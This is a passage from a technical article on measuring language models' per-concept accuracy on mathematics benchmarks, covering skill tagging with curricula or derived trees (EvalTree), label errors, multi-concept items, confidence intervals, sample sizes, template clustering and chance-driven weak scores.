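| GPT-4o mini | 1,521 K–5 items | 12–31 skills, one per item | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini, after filtering | the same | up to 15 skills | 77% |
| GPT-4o, after filtering | the same | up to 15 skills | 80% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 400 of the 4,118 questions | 480 concepts | 79% |
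| GPT-4.1 mini | 325 examples from the New York standards | 480 concepts | 59% |

The last two rows come from the same tagger but were scored differently. New York's own examples come with official answers, and on these the tagger gave 192 correct labels, 74 wrong ones and none for the other 59. For the 400 questions, someone checked the labels that the model had proposed, and people may well accept a plausible label that they would not have chosen themselves. The 79% could therefore be somewhat too high.

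A tagger can also provide a shortlist for a person to choose from. In mathematics, GPT-4o's top five suggestions after filtering included the right skill for about 90% of items. (The figure in the study's abstract is more than 95%, but with the filter only kindergarten and grade 1 mathematics reached that.) Filtering sometimes removes the right skill before the model makes its suggestions. In grade 5 reading, the share of items with the right skill in GPT-4o mini's top five fell from 97% to 84% with filtering.

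All these taggers are at least a year and a half old. Today's best models would probably do better, but they are unlikely to reach 100% because people don't fully agree on the labels either. For *EDUMATH* (2025), an education student labelled 1,027 word problems with Virginia's standards, and a colleague with teaching experience often removed some of the labels as superfluous.

### Letting a model propose the categories

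An evaluator may have no suitable curriculum, or may suspect that a model's weaknesses don't follow its divisions. EvalTree, the method by which Zeng and colleagues sorted the MATH problems into finer skills, builds a tree from the items alone. It works in four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o mini in their experiments, reads each item with its solution and writes a short phrase describing the skill it requires. The phrase should leave out the details of the item, such as its numbers and names.
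2. An embedding model turns each phrase into a long list of numbers, or vector, so that phrases with similar meanings get vectors that are close together.
3. A clustering algorithm called K-means splits the vectors into groups. It places a chosen number of centres, assigns every vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats this until the groups settle. EvalTree tries every number of groups from 2 to 10, keeps the best split, and then splits each group again in the same way.
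4. Working upward from the items, a language model writes a description for each group that summarizes the descriptions of the groups below it.

To choose the best split in step 3, EvalTree uses the silhouette score. For item $i$, let $a_i$ be its mean distance to the other items in its group and $b_i$ its mean distance to the items in the nearest other group. Then

$$\text{silhouette}_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)} .$$

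The score is close to 1 for an item well inside its group and negative for one closer to another group. EvalTree averages the score over all the items and takes the split with the highest average. If no split has a positive average, EvalTree stops dividing the group.

Building the tree doesn't use any model's results, so the same tree can be used for many models. To find a particular model's weaknesses, the evaluator chooses an accuracy threshold, say 40%, and works down from the top. At each group, a binomial test gives the probability of so few correct answers if the model's true accuracy were 40%. The group passes the test if this probability is below 5%. EvalTree reports a group as a weakness if it has at least 5 items and passes, and if every direct subgroup with 20 or more items also passes. Otherwise it continues into the subgroups.

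The condition on subgroups keeps the reported weaknesses specific. Suppose a model solves 25 of 100 geometry items: 5 of 50 on circles and 20 of 50 on angles. Its accuracy is clearly below 40% on geometry as a whole but exactly 40% on angles, so geometry doesn't meet the condition. EvalTree therefore skips geometry and goes on to circles, where the model is weak.

The test is demanding for small groups. With 20 items, a model must get at most 3 right (15%) before EvalTree counts the group as below 40%. A group of 5 can't be counted as below 40% even if the model gets every item wrong, because a model with a true accuracy of 40% would do that 7.8% of the time by chance. However, EvalTree tests many groups without correcting for their number, so some false alarms are likely.

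Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two older methods. TextDiff gives a language model 50 items that the tested model got wrong and 50 that it got right, and asks it to name 20 possible weaknesses. It then finds the items that belong to each weakness and keeps the weaknesses on which the tested model scored lowest. QualEval draws up a list of 20 capabilities from the whole benchmark, without a hierarchy. A language model rates how relevant each capability is to each item, and an optimization program assigns every item to exactly two capabilities.

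It is hard to judge which method is right about a real model because its true weaknesses are unknown. Zeng and colleagues therefore simulated a model and planted ten weaknesses on MATH, such as geometric probability. The simulated model has a 70% chance of solving an item that involves none of these weaknesses. Each weakness an item involves multiplies that chance by 0.2, so an item with one weakness has a 14% chance of being solved. Each method then named ten weaknesses from the simulated results. Precision is the share of items under the named weaknesses that involve a planted one, and recall is the share of items with planted weaknesses that the named weaknesses cover. Both are averaged over weaknesses, and F1 combines them.

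| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalTree | 0.706 | 0.808 | 0.754 |
| TextDiff | 0.479 | 0.945 | 0.636 |
| QualEval | 0.349 | 0.998 | 0.518 |

QualEval had near-perfect recall because its categories are so broad that ten of them cover almost every planted weakness, along with a great many items that have none. EvalTree missed more weaknesses but had much higher precision. The simulation was repeated with milder weaknesses and on WildChat10K, a set of 10,000 requests from real conversations with ChatGPT. For most numbers of named weaknesses, EvalTree's F1 was higher than the best F1 that either of the other methods reached with any number.

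These tests may favour EvalTree somewhat, since several of the planted weaknesses are about as narrow as its categories. But TextDiff also had an advantage, because it matched items to weaknesses using the same procedure as the scoring did.

They also tested the methods on real models, using one part of each benchmark to find weaknesses and the rest to measure performance on them. Models consistently scored lowest on the weaknesses EvalTree found, on both MATH and WildChat10K. TextDiff listed matrices and geometric transformations among ten weaknesses of Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, but the model scored 60% and 50% on these in the held-out items, above its overall accuracy of 49%. EvalTree was also the cheapest. For 20 weaknesses on MATH, TextDiff cost about 20 times as much in model use and QualEval about 8 times as much.

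### Choosing between a curriculum and a derived tree

Curriculum concepts are easier to interpret than EvalTree's, because teachers defined them and anyone can look up the definitions. EvalTree's names vary a lot in quality. The name "Vieta's formulas" (which relate the roots of a polynomial to its coefficients) is precise enough for a developer to act on. But for Llama 3.1 8B, EvalTree reported "Analyzing and applying geometric properties, relationships, and transformation across various contexts and configurations", which could describe most of geometry.

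Balakrishnan, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *COMPREHEND*, tried to measure this problem on 256 real user requests. They had a language model estimate how much of a category's description applied to the requests in that category. The average was 22.6% for EvalTree and 41.7% for their own method, which pairs similar requests, describes what each pair has in common, and repeats this up the tree. They made EvalTree split every group in two, which is not its normal setting, and school mathematics is much more uniform than general user requests. The category names for a mathematics benchmark may therefore be better than these figures suggest. But even 41.7% isn't very high, so an evaluator should read some of the items in a category before trusting its name.

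With a curriculum, the evaluator can see which concepts have no items, as with GSM8K. A derived tree has categories only for what is in the benchmark, so the evaluator can't tell from it that, for example, cylinder problems are missing. However, a derived tree has a place for every item, while a curriculum may have none for a competition problem beyond the school syllabus.

Derived categories can also reveal patterns that nobody thought to look for and that no curriculum would have a category for. When Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, GPT-4 ranked surprisingly low in one category. That category contained an unusual number of toxic requests, and voters mostly preferred the models that complied.

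Categories should also be stable, so that an area that looks weak on one set of items still looks weak on another. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TIDE* with five recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on four general benchmarks. They built each tree on half the items, ranked the weak categories from worst to best, and compared this ranking with the one on the other half. A rank correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. EvalTree's correlations ranged from −0.87 to 1, with a median of 0.35.

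I'd expect much of this instability to come from small numbers.

Many of the correlations are multiples of 0.1 or 0.2, which is typical of rankings with only four or five categories. In rankings this short, one swap changes the correlation a lot.

Chen and colleagues' own method did much better, with a median of 0.90. A language model proposes several ways of dividing the items, and the program keeps the one that best separates items the tested models get right from those they get wrong, or that best separates the tested models from one another. But the categories depend on which models were tested. With next year's models, the program may divide the items differently, and the old and new profiles would then have different rows.

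Language models can also divide a subject too finely. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Identifying Knowledge Components* (2025), a model labelled 646 multiple-choice questions with the skills they require. Even after a program merged labels with similar wording, 273 to 511 remained, depending on the similarity threshold, while experts had used 101. That leaves one or two questions per label, compared with about six for the experts' labels, which also predicted student performance slightly better.

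A curriculum has a clear advantage over a derived tree for comparing benchmarks. If two benchmarks have items for the same standard, an evaluator can compare or pool them. Trees derived from different benchmarks usually have different categories. Zeng and colleagues partly solved this by sorting the items of a second benchmark, CollegeMath, into the tree they had built for MATH, assigning each item to the nearest group at every level. But the nearest group may be a poor fit, since even an item on a topic that MATH doesn't cover is assigned to one.

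For school subjects, it therefore seems best to base the profile on a curriculum. A derived tree is more useful as a second step, for example to find which kinds of cylinder problem a model gets wrong, if there are enough such problems.

### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 40% on cylinders and 90% on everything else, and 16% of the items labelled "cylinders" belong elsewhere. The observed score is then

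$$0.84 \times 40\% + 0.16 \times 90\% = 48\% .$$

In general, if a share $e$ of a concept's items is misfiled, the true score is $s$, and the model scores $r$ on the misfiled items, then

$$s_{\text{observed}} = (1-e)\,s + e\,r = s + e\,(r - s).$$

The error is the share of misfiled items times the difference in accuracy between those items and the ones that belong, here 0.16 × 50 = 8 points. It pulls the score towards the model's accuracy on other concepts, so misfiling usually makes the model look better on its weak concepts and worse on its strong ones. Collecting more items doesn't reduce the error if the tagger keeps making the same mistakes.

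The size of the error depends on where the wrong items come from. If they come from neighbouring concepts such as cones and spheres, on which the model might score 60%, the observed score for cylinders is 43% instead of 48%. Mistakes between neighbours also don't affect the score one level up, because a cone problem filed under cylinders still counts correctly towards solid shapes. Since most of GPT-4's tags in MathFish were at least in the right domain, bad tagging should distort scores for broad topics much less than scores for single standards.

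Tagging errors distort scores most for rare concepts. Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 1,000 items are about cylinders, and a model scores 40% on those and 90% on the rest. A tagger finds 16 of the 20 and wrongly adds 1% of the other 980, or about 10. Of the 26 items labelled "cylinders", 38% are mislabelled, and the observed score rises from 40% to about 59%. This hides more than a third of the 50-point gap, even though the tagger was right about 99% of the other items. An evaluator should therefore check how many of the items under each concept belong there, instead of relying on the tagger's overall accuracy.

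Wrong labels matter less for results that average over many concepts. Cui and colleagues studied whether models that solve an advanced question also solve the easier questions it builds on. When students got an advanced question right, they also solved all of the easier ones 73% of the time, compared with 48% for the best model. On the questions whose labels a person had confirmed, the figures were 82% and 56%, so the gap was almost the same. Wrong labels therefore probably don't explain the gap, but they could still distort the score for any single one of the 480 concepts, which have about nine questions each on average.

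The formula assumes that misfiled items are typical of the concepts they come from, but they may not be. Taggers may be more likely to misplace long or unusual problems, which models also get wrong more often. The misfiled items could then make a model's score on a concept misleadingly low. EvalTree has a related risk on benchmarks that provide only final answers, such as MMLU. Zeng and colleagues labeled the items in these benchmarks using GPT-4o mini's own solutions, so a wrong solution could also lead to a label for the wrong skill.

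An evaluator who knows $e$ and $r$ can reverse the formula: (48% − 0.16 × 90%) / 0.84 = 40%. But finding $e$ for a concept means checking its items by hand, and with only twenty items, correcting the labels is simpler. Checking the ten lowest-scoring concepts takes about 200 judgements. The checker shouldn't know which items the model got wrong, because people are tempted to find fault with the labels of items that lower the score. Some concepts with middling scores are also worth checking, since misfiled items may be hiding a weakness there.

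### Items that need several concepts

Many problems involve more than one concept. To find how much water is in a cylindrical tank that is three quarters full, a model has to understand both cylinders and fractions. A wrong answer alone doesn't show which concept caused the error.

How we count items that need more than one concept can change a profile considerably. For example, a hypothetical benchmark has 20 items that need only cylinders, 20 that need only fractions, and 10 that need both. A model solves 8 of the cylinder items, 18 of the fraction items, and 4 of the mixed items.

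| How the mixed items count | Cylinders | Fractions |
|---|---|---|
| Fully under both concepts | 12 of 30 (40%) | 22 of 30 (73%) |
| Half under each | 10 of 25 (40%) | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Only under cylinders, as the main concept | 12 of 30 (40%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Not at all | 8 of 20 (40%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |

The model is good at fractions, but its score ranges from 73% to 90% depending on how mixed items are counted. Counting them fully under both concepts makes the model look weaker at fractions than it is, because its failures on cylinders count against fractions too. This gets worse if the tagger assigns too many labels, as GPT-4 did in MathFish. *From Solver to Tutor* (2026), which reused the MathFish tagging procedure, allowed at most four standards per problem, which prevents the worst excesses but is still a lot for a short word problem.

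Counting an item as half under each of two concepts, or a third under each of three, keeps the total equal to the number of items and the aggregate score a weighted mean of the concept scores. But a wrong answer then counts equally against each concept, even when one clearly caused the error. QualEval's rule of exactly two capabilities per item is more arbitrary because it forces a second label on items that need only one.

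Using only each question's main concept gives the simplest profile, provided the evaluator can identify that concept. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) did this for 4,036 multiple-choice mathematics questions by keeping the first concept listed for each. This left 52 concepts. The 25 most common covered 3,846 questions, and the other 27 averaged about 7 questions each. A concept that is rarely the main one, such as converting units, can be almost absent from such a profile even though many questions depend on it.

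Leaving out mixed items gives the cleanest scores, but it leaves fewer items in each cell and excludes problems that test whether a model can combine concepts. A practical compromise is to report the score on single-concept items next to the score on all items that need the concept. In the example, fractions would have 90% and 73%, and the gap would suggest that the model fails mixed items for a reason other than fractions. The reason could be cylinders or the extra steps that mixed problems tend to require.

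More detailed grading can sometimes settle the matter. *CRAFT* (2026) sorts individual grading criteria instead of whole items. A solution to the tank problem could then pass the criterion for taking three quarters of the volume and fail the one for the cylinder formula. This requires grading the steps, but most mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer. Even then, an evaluator can record all the concepts each item needs in a table called a Q-matrix and use a statistical model to estimate which concepts the language model has mastered.

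## How much a score on twenty questions can tell

If a model answers 13 of 20 cylinder questions correctly, its concept score is 65%, but another 20 could easily have given 55% or 75%. Whether this variation matters depends on what the 20 questions are a sample of.

Sometimes a test's questions are the full set of interest rather than a sample. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving theory test with a published list of questions, where only performance on that list counts. In a concept score, the 20 questions usually stand for all the questions that pupils or users might ask about a concept, such as cylinders. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, written for the American standards agency NIST, call accuracy on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy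 on the wider population "generalized accuracy". According to NIST's announcement, *New Report*, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

### What repeated runs can fix

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can solve an item on one run and fail it on the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates this run-to-run error from the error that comes from the choice of items. Let $x_i$ be the model's chance of solving item $i$. If the model answers $n$ items $K$ times each, and $s$ is its average score, then

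$$\operatorname{Var}(s) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[x(1-x)]}{K}\right).$$

$\operatorname{Var}(x)$ measures how much the model's chance of answering correctly varies across the questions on a concept. The other term, the run-to-run variance, is the only one that shrinks as $K$ grows. If the score only has to describe these 20 items, $\operatorname{Var}(x)$ drops out, and enough runs can make the score as precise as needed.

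The table gives the standard error, the typical size of the error, for three invented models. Each has an average accuracy of 50% on cylinders and answers 20 items.

| The model's chances on cylinder questions | These 20 items, 1 run | These 20 items, 10 runs | All cylinder questions, 1 run | All cylinder questions, 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves half, never solves the rest | 0 | 0 | 11.2 points | 11.2 points |
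| Spread evenly from 0 to 100% | 9.1 points | 2.9 points | 11.2 points | 7.1 points |
| 50% on every question | 11.2 points | 3.5 points | 11.2 points | 3.5 points |

Repeated runs don't help with the first model, because it makes the same mistakes every time. In the middle row, which is Miller's own example, run-to-run differences account for two thirds of the variance in a single run. Repetition therefore helps a good deal, but even infinitely many runs would leave an error of 6.5 points. The choice of items sets a limit that only more items can lower, even when it isn't the main source of error in a single run.

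After one run, the error for all cylinder questions is 11.2 points in every row. When answers are marked right or wrong, the two variances always add up to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the average accuracy. An evaluator can therefore estimate the total error from a single run without knowing how much each variance contributes.

Competition mathematics has many small question sets. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on sets that included the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American high-school competition, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. Developers reduce this variation by averaging many runs. According to *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), which describes a model trained for mathematics and code, averaging 64 runs on AIME 2024 reduced the standard deviation to 0.7 points. This average is very precise for these 30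 problems, but the choice of problems would still add an error of 5.3 points if the model's chances of solving AIME problems in general were spread evenly from 0 to 100%.

Counting repeated answers as extra items is a mistake. Ten runs on 20 items give 200 answers, but answers to the same item tend to agree. If $\rho$ is the correlation between them, $K$ answers are worth

$$\frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

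independent ones, which can never exceed $1/\rho$. In the middle row of the table $\rho$ is one third, so ten answers per item are worth 2.5, and the 200 answers are worth 50 items. Real correlations can be higher. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models classify each item of one benchmark ten times and found that the ten results were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

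Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, doesn't solve the problem either. On a true-or-false test at temperature zero, a model always answers correctly the items on which it had a better than even chance and always fails the others. This moves it from the middle row of the table to the top one. Its score no longer changes between runs, but the variance between items triples, as Miller points out. Wang measured a similar shift when comparing models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. The choice of items caused most of the noise at a temperature of 0.2, and differences between runs caused most of it at 0.8, but the total noise stayed about the same.

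Schroeder and colleagues took a majority vote over several runs in their science test. This also reduces run-to-run noise, but it changes what the score measures. An item a model solves 60% of the time counts as solved in 65% of three-run votes, while an item it solves 30% of the time counts as solved in only 22%. Averaging the runs avoids this.

### From a score to an interval

For a model that answers $c$ of $n$ items correctly in one run, the usual standard error and 95% interval are

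$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}, \qquad s \pm 1.96 \times \text{SE}, \qquad s = \frac{c}{n}.$$

This is the normal-approximation interval. It works well for large benchmarks but fails for small ones with high scores. If a model solves 20 out of 20 questions, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never gets a cylinder question wrong. At 19 out of 20, the interval extends to 105%.

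The trouble is that the formula uses the observed score to estimate the error. The Wilson interval instead goes through the possible true accuracies $p$ and keeps each one for which the observed score is within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that $p$ itself would produce:

$$|s - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

Solving this for $p$ gives

$$\frac{s + \frac{z^2}{2n}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}.$$

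The centre of the interval is the score the model would have with about four more items, half of them right. For a perfect score, the lower end is $n/(n+z^2)$, which is 20/23.84 = 84% for 20 items. For the 180 out of 180 that *LatentMD* (2026) reports in a study of formatting errors, it is 97.9%.

A Bayesian evaluator can get nearly the same result by another route. Before seeing any answers, she treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After $c$ correct answers out of $n$, her beliefs about the true accuracy follow a Beta distribution,

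$$p \sim \text{Beta}(c + 1,\; n - c + 1),$$

and she reports the range that contains its middle 95%. Given her starting assumption, the true accuracy has a 95% probability of being in that range. A confidence interval such as Wilson's has a less direct meaning: if many evaluators repeated the test with fresh items, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true accuracy.

| Correct out of 20 | Normal approximation | Wilson | Beta posterior |
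|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (50%) | 28–72% | 30–70% | 30–70% |
| 13 (65%) | 44–86% | 43–82% | 43–82% |
| 16 (80%) | 62–98% | 58–92% | 58–92% |
| 19 (95%) | 85–105% | 76–99% | 76–99% |
| 20 (100%) | 100–100% | 84–100% | 84–100% |

The choice of method matters much less for large samples. In an example with 300 cases, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gets 84.3–91.7% from the normal approximation and 83.8–91.2% from Wilson's formula.

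Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested these intervals in a simulation where they knew the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%. For each one they simulated 200 tests at each of four lengths (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), or 80,000 tests in all. They then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. They also included the bootstrap, which estimates the error by repeatedly resampling the observed answers, and the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is guaranteed to contain the true accuracy at least 95% of the time.

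Intervals from the normal approximation and the bootstrap contained the true value too rarely, especially on the smallest tests. Even with 100 items, the 95% normal interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Beta intervals contained it close to 95% of the time at every test size, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Beta intervals for small tests, and since standard software includes both, there is little reason to use anything else for concept scores.

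The simulation somewhat favours the Beta posterior because it draws the true accuracies in the way that method assumes. When the accuracies came from narrower ranges, the Beta intervals were too wide for small tests, which errs on the side of caution. The coverage figures are also averages over many accuracies, and the normal approximation does far worse when the true accuracy is near 100%. A model with a true accuracy of 95% solves all 20 items 36% of the time, and the normal interval then misses the true accuracy. Across all possible scores for this model, the normal interval contains the true accuracy only 64% of the time, compared with 92% for Wilson's.

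For planning a benchmark, it is enough to know roughly how far the Wilson interval extends on each side of its centre:

| Items per concept | Score near 50% | Score near 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±26 points | ±23 points |
| 20 | ±20 points | ±17 points |
| 50 | ±13 points | ±11 points |
| 100 | ±10 points | ±8 points |
| 400 | ±5 points | ±4 points |

Most concepts in ConceptMath have about 20 items, which puts them in the second row. A difference of 10 or 15 points between two of these concepts is therefore weak evidence that a model is better at one than the other. Larger gaps can be convincing even with a moderate number of items. GPT-4's 38% on the 60 counting problems in FineMath has an interval of 27% to 51%, far below its overall 73%. Even a model that solves all 85 heredity questions in the science test of Schroeder and colleagues could have a true accuracy of 96%.

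### How many items a concept needs

An evaluator can also start from the weakness she wants to find. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time across a subject, and she wants to notice if its true accuracy on cylinders is only 65%. She uses a one-sided test because she is looking only for weak concepts. She accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the model's true accuracy on cylinders is also 80%, and she wants an 80% chance of noticing the weakness if it is 65% (80% power).

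Her alarm threshold has to be far enough below 80% to make false alarms rare, and far enough above 65% for a truly weak concept to fall below it most of the time. The gap of 15 points must cover both distances, which gives

$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2 ,$$

with $p_0 = 0.80$, $p_1 = 0.65$, $z_\alpha = 1.645$ for the 5% level and $z_\beta = 0.842$ for 80% power. The result is about 50 items. If she tests 50 concepts at once, a level of 0.1% is more suitable, because 50 tests at 5% would raise too many false alarms. Then $z_\alpha$ is 3.09 and she needs about 120 items per concept, or 6,000 in all. (The formula is approximate, and an exact calculation at the 5% level gives somewhat more than 50.)

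| | 5% level | 0.1% level |
|---|---|---|
| Items needed to detect a concept at 65% | about 50 | about 120 |
| Highest score out of 20 that raises an alarm | 12 | 9 |
| Chance of detecting a concept at 65% with 20 items | 40% | 5% |
| True accuracy that 20 items detect 80% of the time | about 53% | about 38% |

If a model's true accuracy on a concept is 65%, an evaluator using 20 items and the stricter level would fail to flag that concept 95% of the time. The test can find concepts that a model gets wrong most of the time, but it usually misses moderate weaknesses, so a model may still be weak on a concept that isn't flagged.

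Comparing two models on the same concept is harder in one way, because both scores are uncertain. But if both models answer the same items, an unusually hard item lowers both scores, and much of the error from the choice of items cancels. Miller's formula for the smallest difference that a test can detect with 80% power takes this into account:

$$\delta = (z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K + \sigma_B^2/K}{n}} .$$

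Here $\omega^2$ is the variance between items of the difference in the two models' chances, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their run-to-run variances. Suppose each model's chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models. Then $\omega^2$ is 1/12 and each run-to-run variance is 1/6. With 20 items, the smallest detectable difference is about 40 points after one run and 21 points after ten. (Miller uses 1/9 for $\omega^2$, which seems to be a slip. His estimate that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions should be about 730.)

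Repeated runs are especially useful for comparing models. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that run-to-run differences usually caused more of the noise than the choice of items. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest statistically significant difference fell from 11 points to between 2 and 4 when he compared the models item by item and averaged over many runs.

### Items from the same template

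All these calculations assume that the items are independent. Five problems made from one template with different numbers aren't independent, and neither are five questions about the same passage. A model that confuses radius and diameter may fail every version of a problem that gives the diameter, so the fourth and fifth failures add little information.

If each template supplies $m$ items and $\rho$ is now the correlation between results on items from the same template, then $n$ items are worth

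$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For 20 items from four templates, with five items each, this gives:

| Correlation within a template | Independent items they are worth | Margin for a score near 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | ±20 points |
| 0.2 | 11 | ±25 points |
| 0.5 | 7 | ±30 points |
| 1 | 4 | ±35 points |

Miller calculated how much grouped questions increased the standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the standard error was 3.05 times as large once he allowed for the grouping, so each question gave about a ninth as much information as an independent one. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in many languages, and only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test.

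*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark about faults in industrial equipment, is an even more extreme case, with about 45 questions from each of 118 diagnostic rules. Its analysis reports that a model's accuracy varied between rules with an average standard deviation of 22.2 points, which implies a margin of 1.96 × 22.2/√118, or about 4 points. That is over three times the 1.2-point margin that a score of 75% would have if the more than 5,000 questions were independent. The analysis also gives a correlation of about 0.9 within rules, which would make the questions only as informative as about 130 independent ones and widen the margin to 7.5 points, but this looks too pessimistic given the reported variation between rules.

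Templates are common in mathematics because they make new items easy to produce. *VAR-MATH* (2025) turned 37 competition problems into 183 variants, which provide as much information as somewhere between 37 and 183 independent problems. The grammars in *MathCAMPS* can produce any number of problems for a standard, but adding problems makes a model's score precise only for the kinds of problem that the grammar can produce. A teacher might test the same standard with other kinds of problem, and adding more from the grammar doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how the model would do on those.

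Questions can also be related without a label showing it, for example when two textbooks contain nearly the same problem. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups questions by similarity of meaning, estimates the number of groups from the data, and finds such dependence in widely used benchmarks.

Whether to treat a group of items as a cluster again depends on what the items are a sample of. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) treated the 14 categories of a benchmark as clusters, and the number of items needed to separate two neighbouring models rose from 432 to 13,621. This is appropriate if the categories are a sample of many possible ones. The concepts in a curriculum are usually all the ones an evaluator cares about, so an average over them doesn't need a correction for clustering by concept. It does need one for clustering by template, because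 the templates within each concept are still a sample.

The standard correction is the clustered standard error, which Miller recommends for grouped questions. It adds up the deviations from the average within each template $t$ before squaring them:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_t \Big(\sum_{i \in t}(y_i - s)\Big)^2},$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model solves 5, 5, 4 and 0 of the five items from four cylinder templates. Its score is 70%, and the ordinary standard error is 10 points. The clustered one is 21 points, because nearly all the failures come from a single template.

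But in small cells this formula can fail as badly as the normal interval does at 20 out of 20. If all 20 items come from one template, the deviations always add up to zero, so the clustered standard error is zero whatever the score. It is also zero if the items come from four templates and the model solves exactly three of the five items from each. With four templates, the estimate of how much templates differ rests on only four numbers and is often much too small.

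Bowyer and colleagues also simulated grouped questions. On small tests, neither the ordinary nor the clustered normal interval had the right coverage. Only a Bayesian model did, in which each group has its own accuracy and the data are used to estimate how much these accuracies vary around the overall accuracy. They generated the simulated data from this same model, which helped it. With four templates, its result also depends heavily on what the evaluator assumes about how much templates differ.

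Evaluators would do better to avoid this problem when collecting the items. Twenty different cylinder questions give more information than four questions in five versions each. If a concept does contain variants, the evaluator should report the number of templates next to the number of items.

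## Telling a weak concept from bad luck

Every profile has a lowest score. To judge whether it reflects a real weakness, an evaluator needs to know how low it would be if the model were equally good at every concept. With many concepts and few items per concept, it would be surprisingly low.

### What chance alone produces

Imagine a model with a true accuracy of 44% on each of 43 concepts, tested on 18 items per concept. These numbers are close to those for LLaMA2-13B on ConceptMath's English elementary questions. The model gets about 8 items right per concept on average, but luck spreads the scores widely:

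| | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Best concept | 70% |
| Mean of the other 33 concepts | 48% |
| Mean of the ten lowest | 29% |
| Worst concept | 19% |

The figures follow from the binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in 18 tosses of a biased coin. Let $F(k)$ be the probability that one concept gets $k$ or fewer items right. The worst of 43 concepts scores above $k$ only if all of them do, so

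$$P(\text{worst} \le k) = 1 - (1 - F(k))^{43}.$$

A model has a 1.5% chance of getting 3 or fewer items right (17%) on any single concept, but a 47% chance of doing so on at least one of the 43. A score this low is therefore quite ordinary for the lowest concept in a profile, though it would be remarkable for a concept chosen in advance.

The same formula gives the chance of at least one false alarm when an evaluator tests every concept at the 5% level. *Controlling false positive rates in research and its clinical implications* puts this chance at 40% for ten tests and 54% for fifteen. For 43 tests it is 89%, and on average about two concepts would look significantly weak even if none were.

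### The ten lowest scores of LLaMA2-13B

Wu and colleagues published LLaMA2-13B's accuracy on its ten weakest English elementary concepts. Each concept has between 16 and 20 items, so most of these percentages fit only one combination of correct answers and total items. For example, 5.88% has to be 1 out of 17. The model scored zero on cones, which fits any number of items, but two retrained versions scored 17.65% and 23.53% on the same concept, so it must have 17 items. The table is a new calculation from these figures. The p-value is the probability that a model with a true accuracy of 44% would get so few items right.

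| Concept | Correct | Score | Wilson interval | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cones | 0 of 17 | 0% | 0–18% | 0.00005 | 0.0012 |
| Spheres | 1 of 17 | 6% | 1–27% | 0.0008 | 0.0023 |
| Polygons | 2 of 18 | 11% | 3–33% | 0.0032 | 0.0035 |
| Rational number | 2 of 17 | 12% | 3–34% | 0.0052 | 0.0047 |
| Cylinders | 2 of 17 | 12% | 3–34% | 0.0052 | 0.0058 |
| Angles | 2 of 17 | 12% | 3–34% | 0.0052 | 0.0070 |
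| Probability | 3 of 16 | 19% | 7–43% | 0.034 | 0.0081 |
| Perimeter | 5 of 19 | 26% | 12–49% | 0.091 | 0.0093 |
| Volume | 5 of 18 | 28% | 12–51% | 0.124 | 0.0105 |
| Proportional | 5 of 18 | 28% | 12–51% | 0.124 | 0.0116 |

The ten scores average 15%. Chance alone would give an average of 29%, rarely more than about 5 points higher or lower, so at least some of the weaknesses are real. But LLaMA2-13B scored 37 points lower on these ten concepts than on the other 33, and chance would produce 19 points of that gap even if the model had no weak concepts.

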